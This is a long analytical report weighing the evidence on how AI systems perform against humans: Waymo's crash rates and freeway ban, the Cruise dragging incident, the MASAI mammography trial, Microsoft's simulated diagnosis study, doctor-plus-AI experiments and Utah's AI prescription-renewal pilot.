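At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after hitting the back of a Waymo. If these were the only two by June 2026, Waymo's true fatal crash rate could be anywhere from 96 percent below the human rate to about 20 percent above it. To rule out a rate as high as the human one, Waymo would need to reach a total of about 330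 million miles without a third fatal crash. At about four million miles a week, it should reach that mileage by the end of 2026.

Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results give a reason to expect fewer deaths, but they depend on how accurately the simulations model other road users' reactions.

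### Checks by other researchers

Teoh and colleagues adjusted for unreported crashes by reducing Waymo's count instead of raising the human one. They read the report of each Waymo crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Whether Waymo's crash rate is higher or lower than the human rate depends on that judgment. Driverless Waymos had 372 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. The researchers kept 64 of the 372, which lowered Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million, 68 percent below the human rate (95 percent interval 60 to 75).

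Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if the study had counted 203 Waymo crashes. To reach that number, 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes it discarded, or 45 percent, would have to belong in the count. The study's own check suggests a smaller error. Across all companies, 16 percent of the crashes it classified as too minor to report showed signs of police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's discarded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44 percent below the human rate.

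Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.49. The two methods still find similar reductions, 82 percent and 81 percent, and each applies the same standard to people and machines. Combining Waymo's crash count from the first method with the human rate from the second would give a reduction of only 55 percent.

The two methods' results differ more for individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and about 76 percent fewer injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not reweight by neighbourhood. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

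Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which other people make against a vehicle's insurer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Unlike Waymo's own crash counts, claims also reflect who was to blame. *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, a journalist's review in Understanding AI, similarly found that most of 45 major crashes were due to human error. The one most clearly attributable to Waymo happened when a front wheel came off.

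*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from every company with the mix among human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them. Single-vehicle crashes and those in which a turning car crosses oncoming traffic made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Because the method uses only crash data and not mileage, it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often.

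Few of these checks are fully independent of the company. Swiss Re's studies had Waymo co-authors, and IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage. Teoh and his co-author David Kidd have written a checklist of research methods with Waymo staff. The only Waymo data Jang needed were its compulsory crash reports, but operators write the descriptions in those reports. A language model that Jang used to sort them missed 18 percent of airbag crashes because the description left out the airbag, even though a separate field recorded it.

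### Which drivers, and whose driving

The human baseline includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that it therefore measures how people actually drive, and that a crash rate below this baseline does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

At the usual confidence level, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is no more than 15 percent of the human average. An attentive driver would need at least 85 percent fewer serious crashes than the average driver to match even that upper limit. A driver with 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than average would match Waymo's rate for those crashes. By this rough comparison, a careful person could plausibly come much closer to Waymo on minor crashes than on serious ones.

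Newer cars explain little of the difference. When the insurance researchers compared Waymo only with people driving recent-model cars, the reductions were 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injury, only slightly smaller than before.

Waymo's crashes injure fewer people partly because its cars are often empty. About half of the driverless Waymos in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Jang found that 28 percent of serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers, but that the figure rose to 44 percent when the driverless car had a passenger. Occupancy thus accounts for about 42 percent of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that its cars crash less often, but some of the reduction in injuries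 still comes from the cars being empty.

The record also includes the work of human staff. When a Waymo encounters a confusing situation, it can ask a remote agent for information, and Waymo credits these agents with helping it grow safely. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for help at dark traffic lights that requests piled up, and some cars blocked intersections while they waited. The crash statistics are evidence for a system in which people remain available to help, and they don't measure how the cars would do without them.

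### Failures that don't show up as crashes

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymos kept entering work zones. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May.

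*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the order took effect on 11 November. It bars driverless Waymos from all California freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. California freeway rides had already been halted once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

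Waymo's crash statistics, including the 95 percent figure, could not have predicted this problem because they cover only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The statistics also leave out intrusions that hit nobody, however close a road worker was standing. The order does not show that Waymo is worse than people on freeways, because human drivers enter closures too and the state published no rate for either. The three cars' identical mistakes on the same day also illustrate common-mode failure, since every car runs the same software.

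Waymos have also driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district told the company in November 2025 that it had recorded 19 such cases since the start of the school year, including some after a software update meant to prevent them. The next month, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. It had already recalled its software in 2024 and 2025 after cars hit a utility pole, gates and chains. At the end of November 2026 it announced two more recalls on one day, one of them with no fix ready, according to the car site Carscoops.

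Recalls are partly a sign that the safety system works, because one correction can reach every car within days. However, Joshua Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some problems have persisted after a software fix. Crash data would also miss harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as a patient waiting longer because a car blocked an ambulance. Andrew Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete.

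### The modelled driver in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked SUV, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Waymo also said that, based on its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

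Waymo calls this modelled person a NIEON driver, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The model estimates how quickly such a driver would recognise a sudden hazard and brake. To Waymo's credit, this is a higher standard than the average driver. If the two speeds are right, the difference matters a great deal to the child, because a car at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14.

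But the comparison starts both drivers at the same speed in the same place, so it tests only their reactions and leaves out whether a careful person would have been driving 17 miles per hour past double-parked cars at drop-off time. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour reduces the square by 17² − 6², or 253. With the same braking distance, a car starting at about 16 miles per hour or less would have stopped before reaching the child, since 16² is 256. Driving one or two miles per hour slower might therefore have prevented the collision. Many human drivers would have been going faster than 17, and would have hit the child harder than the modelled driver.

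NHTSA set out to examine the same issue, whether the car had used enough caution so close to a school. Waymo's statement gave the model's result but not the calculation behind it, and a company that chooses when to cite a model can cite it only for collisions where the result makes the company look good. The comparison would be more convincing if Waymo ran the model on every crash involving a pedestrian, let the model set the driver's approach speed, and published all the results.

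### Does delay cost lives?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them also leads to avoidable deaths. The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. They modelled US road deaths if automated cars were allowed once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver, and if they were allowed only once they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In the model, the 10 percent rule saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and in some the difference reached hundreds of thousands over 30 years.

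The result depends on early cars leading smoothly to better ones. Suppose cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers take over all driving for ten years, and cars that are 90 percent safer then replace them. The early start prevents the equivalent of one year's deaths at the human rate (10 × 0.10). Each year without the better cars would forgo preventing 0.9 of a year's deaths, so the gain would disappear if a notorious crash turned the public against the technology and delayed them by more than about 13 months. Teoh and colleagues recall that, for Uber and Cruise, one crash each was enough to undermine public confidence and shut down their programmes.

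Waymo's record has since given the argument a stronger basis than a hypothetical 10 percent. In December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared that record in *The New York Times* to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well. Waymo says its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. That figure fits its data, since 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles, over four million miles a week, is 0.8 fewer a week, or about 42 a year. GHSA's comparison of Waymo's results with the national death toll assumes that the same advantage would hold across the country.

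Critics answer that being safer than people is a low bar. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls this better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard". Waymo replies that cities can allow driverless cars while also building safer streets and enforcing speed limits. Both can be right, but what matters to a regulator is that Waymo's record on surface streets supports letting it continue there. That record is much weaker evidence for allowing driverless cars on freeways, in snowy cities or from other companies. Because the benefit is uncertain in those cases, waiting for data would mean fewer lives lost than it would on surface streets.

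Extra traffic could also reduce the benefit. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total miles driven by more than 80 percent before it caused a net increase in crashes. That threshold is too low where its cars replace human driving. Its injury crash rate is only 18 percent of the human rate, so five Waymo miles could replace each human mile without increasing injury crashes. The threshold is too high where its cars make trips that nobody would have made otherwise, because every one of those miles adds some risk.

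### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco alongside Waymo. In April 2023 it announced that its cars had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) later compared the two fleets with human ride-hail drivers in the city. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million miles, slightly fewer than the human benchmark, and Cruise had about 60, significantly more. One fleet had covered only about a million miles and the other about three quarters of a million, and the counts included minor crashes, but the result for Cruise was the opposite of what the company had announced.

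On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Any driver might have hit her after she was thrown into the car's path, but the software's error caused the dragging, which Cruise failed to disclose clearly to regulators.

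Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop. Cruise disputed this, and lawyers it hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video to officials over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

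The episode probably did Cruise more harm than the crash alone would have. It also shows how much outside researchers depend on companies' own accounts. Teoh and colleagues judged crashes largely from operators' narratives, some of which the companies had redacted completely. A narrative like Cruise's first account would have made a serious machine error look like bad luck in a collision that a human driver caused, though the crash count would have stayed the same.

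Waymo's figures are harder to distort because it publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts, and serious crashes leave police records. Waymo reports its own mileage, but it would have had to overstate it more than fivefold to produce the whole reduction in airbag crashes. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its miles by month and place, with and without a driver, so that researchers can run the same test on companies that would not volunteer for it.

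## AI compared with doctors: a breast-screening trial and simulated diagnosis

Waymo's researchers built their human baseline from police records and traffic counts, because nobody assigns car journeys at random to a robotaxi or a human driver. Medical researchers can assign patients at random, so the groups they compare differ only by chance and in the care they receive. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, and the researchers then waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Most other claims that AI outperforms doctors rest on written cases, with no patients being treated. The best known comes from Microsoft, which reported in *Science* in October 2026 that its diagnostic system solved very hard cases more than twice as often as doctors.

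### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two breast radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, but such specialists are in short supply, according to Lund University. A trial led by the university's researchers, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether software could take over some of the reading.

MASAI enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results cover 105,915 of them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women had screening with AI and 52,872 had the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those that the software rated as high-risk.

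Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. They averaged about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so roughly one mammogram in eight still went to two readers.

In MASAI, a radiologist read every image. The trial compared reading by two radiologists with reading by one radiologist and software. The software, rather than a person, decided which women in its group also got a second reader.

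### Why missed cancers are the better count

In the trial, AI raised cancer detection by 29 percent without adding false alarms. Screening programmes often report detection, but it is only a proxy for how much women benefit. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never make a woman ill, and finding one exposes her to treatment she does not need. Others would still be curable if found at the next screening round.

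*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines an interval cancer as a primary breast cancer that screening did not detect and that was diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled one. Women often discover these cancers through symptoms, so the number of interval cancers does not depend on how readily a radiologist calls a shadow suspicious. Finding more tumours at screening lowers that number only if some of them would otherwise have been diagnosed soon afterwards.

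| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The cancer counts are calculated from the published rates and group sizes. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Most of the remaining 65 are therefore probably undetected cancers in the comparison group, some of which may never cause harm.

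Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening caught, so it rises with every extra detection, useful or not. Even if the additional detections had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8 to about 78 percent. The improvement was larger for women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see. For this group, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without it.

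Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. It was 98.5 percent with or without the software, so about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. Radiologists using the software detected more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

### What non-inferiority establishes

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, a type of test that the 1981 task force on airline crews never ran. The trial could succeed only if its data ruled out any result worse than a margin the researchers had set in advance.

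The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it. This is based on only 82 and 93 cases, so the 95 percent range runs from about 0.65 to 1.18, meaning AI support could have cut interval cancers by about a third or raised them by as much as 18 percent. An 18 percent rise would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women. The result would meet a non-inferiority margin of 20 percent but not one of 15 percent. A health service has to decide whether to accept that possible increase in return for 44 percent less reading. It may well do so where radiologists are scarce, because long waits also harm patients.

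Passing the test does not show that AI support misses fewer cancers. If it does cut them by 12 percent, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics in the AI group, which is encouraging, but these are subsets of small numbers. Comparing deaths from breast cancer will take many more years.

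The workload saving also depends on how many radiologists now read each mammogram in a given country. In the United States it is usually one, so a hospital there has no second reader to remove.

Gommers and colleagues list MASAI's funders as the Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government, all of them public or charitable bodies. In AJMC, a US journal on managed care, Gommers said the results "potentially justify using AI to ease the substantial pressure on radiologists' workloads". The trial supports this claim, which is about how many radiologists a screening programme needs per image.

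### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has a broader task than scoring an image. It starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft preprint that preceded the *Science* paper, describes the method and turns 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters.

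A language model called the Gatekeeper stood in for the patient and the laboratory. It had the whole case file, including the answer, and released a finding only when asked. If a player ordered a test that the file did not cover, the Gatekeeper made up a result consistent with the case. An earlier version had replied "Not Available", which hinted to players that they were on the wrong track. A second model, the Judge, scored the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or more counted as correct, because a diagnosis that close would lead to largely the same treatment.

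MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and gave a wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of care. When the same model played the panel, its questions to the patient covered hand sanitiser, a targeted test confirmed the answer, and the total cost was $795.

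The panel lowered costs more than it raised accuracy. On its own, o3 solved 78.6 percent of the cases at an average cost of $7,850 per case. Run as a panel with a budget, it solved 79.9 percent at about $2,400 per case. The most accurate and expensive version of the panel solved 85.5 percent.

AI thus played patient, doctor and examiner, and o3 was both the Judge and the model inside MAI-DxO. Nori and colleagues checked for bias. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and thought four of those grades were too strict.

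### Who the doctors were, and what they could look up

In the preprint, the human baseline was 21 doctors from the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions into the same chat window and could order as many tests as they liked. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and got 19.9 percent right. The best doctor got 41 percent right.

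Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, online references or AI because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The rule was reasonable for that purpose, but it left the doctors without the references they use at work. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised the comparison and argued for AI that makes good doctors better rather than replacing them.

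The 2026 study partly addressed the criticism. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that doctors could consult textbooks and the internet, and that Microsoft added cases from a large database of emergency admissions. The 2026 scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

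| Share of cases solved | 2025 preprint | 2026 *Science* study |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases: MAI-DxO | 80–85.5% | 83% |
| Very hard cases: doctors without references | 20% | 22% |
| Very hard cases: doctors with textbooks and internet | not tested | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases: MAI-DxO | not tested | 80% |
| More typical emergency cases: doctors | not tested | 47% |

The AI's lead over doctors shrank as the comparison became more realistic. In 2025 Microsoft announced that its system was four times as accurate as doctors. The ratio is 2.3 against doctors with references and 1.7 on the emergency cases. These differences are still large. Doctors who could consult any textbook or website got nearly two thirds of the very hard cases wrong, compared with about one sixth for the system.

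The baseline also left out the specialists who normally solve such cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a generalist who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and they ask whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team. In 2026 Microsoft again tested only individual doctors. The result is therefore most relevant where a patient has no specialist to go to.

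### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody in the study examined a patient. When a player asked about the abdomen or the skin, the Gatekeeper replied in clinical language, usually with a finding the patient's real doctors had recorded. An AI that reasons well from such findings might do much worse if it had to get them from a frightened or confused person.

The simulation also had no follow-up. A doctor in a clinic can start a treatment, see the patient again in a week and change course, while participants in the simulation had one chance to name the disease. The only penalty for ordering a test was its price. Nori and colleagues write that a usable system would also have to weigh other factors, including risk, discomfort and delay for the patient.

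The most important gap for safety is that the preprint could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds illness in healthy people, because all 304 patients had a disease notable enough to publish. Suppose that 1,000 people visit a clinic and 10 have a serious hidden disease. A doctor finds 4 of the 10 and wrongly suspects the disease in 1 percent of the others, about 10 people. A machine finds 8 of the 10 but wrongly suspects the disease in 10 percent of the others, about 99 people. A test on only the 10 sick patients would show the machine finding 80 percent of cases and the doctor 40 percent. In the clinic, the machine finds four more cases but sends about 89 more healthy people for tests they don't need. The machine may still be the better choice if the disease is deadly and the tests are harmless, but nobody can judge that without the false-alarm rate. MASAI measured the false-alarm rate in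 both of its groups.

In 2025 Microsoft presented the tool as a complement to doctors, according to *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025), and it has not used the tool's scores to call for removing them. Other people have concluded from a different kind of experiment that doctors should be removed.

### Does a doctor make the AI worse?

The usual way to use a very capable diagnostic system is to have it advise a doctor, who makes the decision. This assumes that the two together will do better than either alone. People who work on medical computing have long held that assumption, which BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls the fundamental theorem of informatics. The counterargument is that once AI is better than the doctor, the doctor mostly hinders it.

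Much of the evidence comes from three randomised experiments. Goh and colleagues ran two, in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. McDuff and colleagues ran the third, using a medical model from Google and hard cases from the same journal. All three also scored the AI alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, sets out the results.

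| Task | Doctor | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score, 2024 (50 doctors, 6 cases) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Decisions about care, score, 2025 (92 doctors, 5 cases) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Right diagnosis in a list of ten, 2025 (20 doctors, 302 cases) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The AI alone clearly outscored doctors using AI on both diagnostic tasks, but the two did equally well on decisions about care. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a 2026 article that cites broader evidence from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved the result when people were better than the model, but when the model was better, the pair did worse than the model alone. According to the article, 75 percent of studies on algorithmic advice found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, and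 experts showed it most strongly.

AI has a wider lead over doctors in newer studies. In 2026 Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 emergency patients at triage, and it named the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67.1 percent of them, against 55.3 percent for doctors. The difference was only nine patients, but the study used real patients' ordinary hospital notes. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes two more experiments, in which systems called MIRA and AMIE outperformed doctors on simulated patients. Both use outdated language models, so systems built on current ones would probably do better.

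The strongest evidence for less involvement by doctors comes from a much narrower task, adjusting insulin doses. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, cites a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. The trial involved real patients, but it measured speed, not complications. An AI can adjust a dose far more often than a busy clinic can, so much of the gain may come from availability rather than better judgment. Utah has gone further and let AI renew some prescriptions without a doctor.

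### What the experiments can and cannot support

In all three experiments, doctors did at least as well with AI as without it. The claim that a doctor makes the result worse is true only in comparison with AI working alone, which is not the care patients get today. These data give hospitals no reason to expect harm from giving their doctors the software.

The AI also relied on human judgment, even when it was labelled as working alone. The *Nature Medicine* comment points out that the experiments used curated case narratives instead of raw clinical notes, so a person had already decided what was relevant. In a real consultation the doctor does that work, so an AI that replaced the doctor would have to do it too.

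Whether a supervising doctor helps depends on the cases where the doctor and the AI disagree. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. If the doctor corrects 5 of its 20 mistakes but changes 10 of its right answers to wrong ones, the total falls to 75. If the same doctor learns where the AI tends to fail, corrects 8 mistakes and spoils only 2 right answers, the total rises to 86. A doctor who would have solved only 36 of the cases alone can therefore still improve the results, as long as they correct more answers than they spoil.

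The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A doctor who makes two of an AI's correct answers wrong without causing harm, but stops one fatal prescription, does more good than harm yet scores worse than the AI alone. The *Nature Medicine* comment cites NOHARM, a test of 31 language models in which the worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 22.2 percent of cases. The models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on tests of medical knowledge, so a high diagnostic score is an imperfect guide to how much harmful advice a supervisor would have to catch.

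### Can better collaboration solve the problem?

Defenders of the supervised arrangement reply that the experiments tested it badly. According to the BMJ article, many participants had never used advanced generative AI and were given a chatbot much as they might be given a new search engine. The article treats retraining, redirecting and replacing doctors as questions for future studies. That is fair, because the low scores of untrained users show only that training might help.

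The evidence for better design is somewhat firmer. In Goh and colleagues' second experiment, doctors using GPT-4 did no better or worse than the model alone. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, one of the researchers, said in The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that the study challenged a view he had voiced for years, that a human and a computer together would do better than either alone.

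Another approach combines doctors' and AI's diagnoses with a formula, so doctors have no chance to reject good advice. Zöller and colleagues took more than 2,000 written cases for which doctors had already submitted some 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses, gave the same cases to five language models, and merged the answers. The combination was more accurate than doctors or models alone, according to UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*. Doctors and models make different mistakes, so a second, independent opinion adds information even when it comes from the less accurate of the two. That benefit will shrink if newer models stop making the mistakes that doctors can catch.

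Doctors find it hard to judge independently in a clinic because they usually see the AI's answer first. This creates a danger besides algorithm aversion, called automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other information contradicts it. *Beyond autonomy*, a radiology journal article arguing for AI as a teammate, warns that experts may defer to the AI even when their own first judgment was right. A doctor who accepts every output adds nothing to safety, and regular use of AI may also erode the skills needed to check it.

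MASAI avoided some of these problems by having software sort the images and mark suspicious areas while a radiologist made the decision. The trial measured the results of the two working together, so any careless reading of mammograms that the software had scored as safe would have shown up as interval cancers. It is good evidence that a person and a machine can share a task without worse results. It can't show whether a radiologist was still needed for the lowest-risk images, because every group had one.

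For diagnosis, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models only as aids to doctors until they have been tested in prospective trials, which follow new patients forward in time. Microsoft is planning one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will describe their problems to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. The study will fill some of the simulation's gaps, for example by including patients with ordinary complaints. But the plan has no group of doctors using the AI, so the study cannot show which arrangement is safest. That would take a trial that compared the AI alone, doctors alone and doctors using the AI, and counted the illnesses each group missed.

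## AI prescription renewals without a doctor in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system help decide whether to renew a patient's prescription, a decision the law otherwise leaves to licensed professionals. Doctronic, a New York start-up whose chatbot answers health questions, runs the system. Most experiments comparing AI with doctors have used written cases, but Utah's pilot involves real patients. It is meant to move the decision from doctors to software in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal, and by the third the software issues renewals by itself and doctors review a small sample afterwards.

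### What the agreement allows

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it power to suspend state rules for companies testing AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Both sides signed it in October 2025 for 12 months. The state's licensing division promised not to penalise the company for unlicensed practice as long as it followed its safety plan. The division also agreed not to act against any doctor who is listed as the prescriber on a renewal without having dealt with the patient.

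The agreement lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and the software may not start a new drug or change a dose. The state says the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
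2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and the drug.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national record of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
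5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI.

Complicated cases, conflicting information and signs of a drug complication also go to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. Medical Economics reported a price of $4 per renewal.

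| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
| Three | Everyone later | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards |

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz has described the phases differently from the agreement, telling Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The drug list has nine classes, so if those are the categories, doctors would check 2,250 renewals before the software worked alone, nine times as many as the agreement requires. The agreement names measures for each phase, such as the rate at which doctors agree with the software, but it sets no figure that Doctronic has to reach.

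Doctronic says it carries a malpractice policy that covers the AI, though the agreement doesn't require one. The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, but the company's terms of service stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said the courts had not worked out who is liable, mostly because no one had yet asked them to decide.

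### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's application cited one study of its system, written by its own scientists, that compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The main diagnosis matched in 81 percent of them and the treatment plan in 99.2 percent. The company then told Fortune that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time, using the figure for treatment plans.

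The study tested urgent care, where patients arrive with a new complaint and need a diagnosis, rather than renewals. A patient who wants a renewal already has a diagnosis and a drug, and the question is whether anything has changed that makes the drug wrong or dangerous. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press).

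Even a high rate of agreement with doctors on renewals would be only an indirect measure of safety, because the harm that matters is injury to patients who take a drug they should have stopped or go without one they need. Most renewals are straightforward, so a careless system can agree with doctors almost all the time. Suppose 1,000 people request a renewal and 20 should be refused. Software that approves everyone would agree with a perfect doctor in 980 cases, or 98 percent, but would wrongly approve the other 20.

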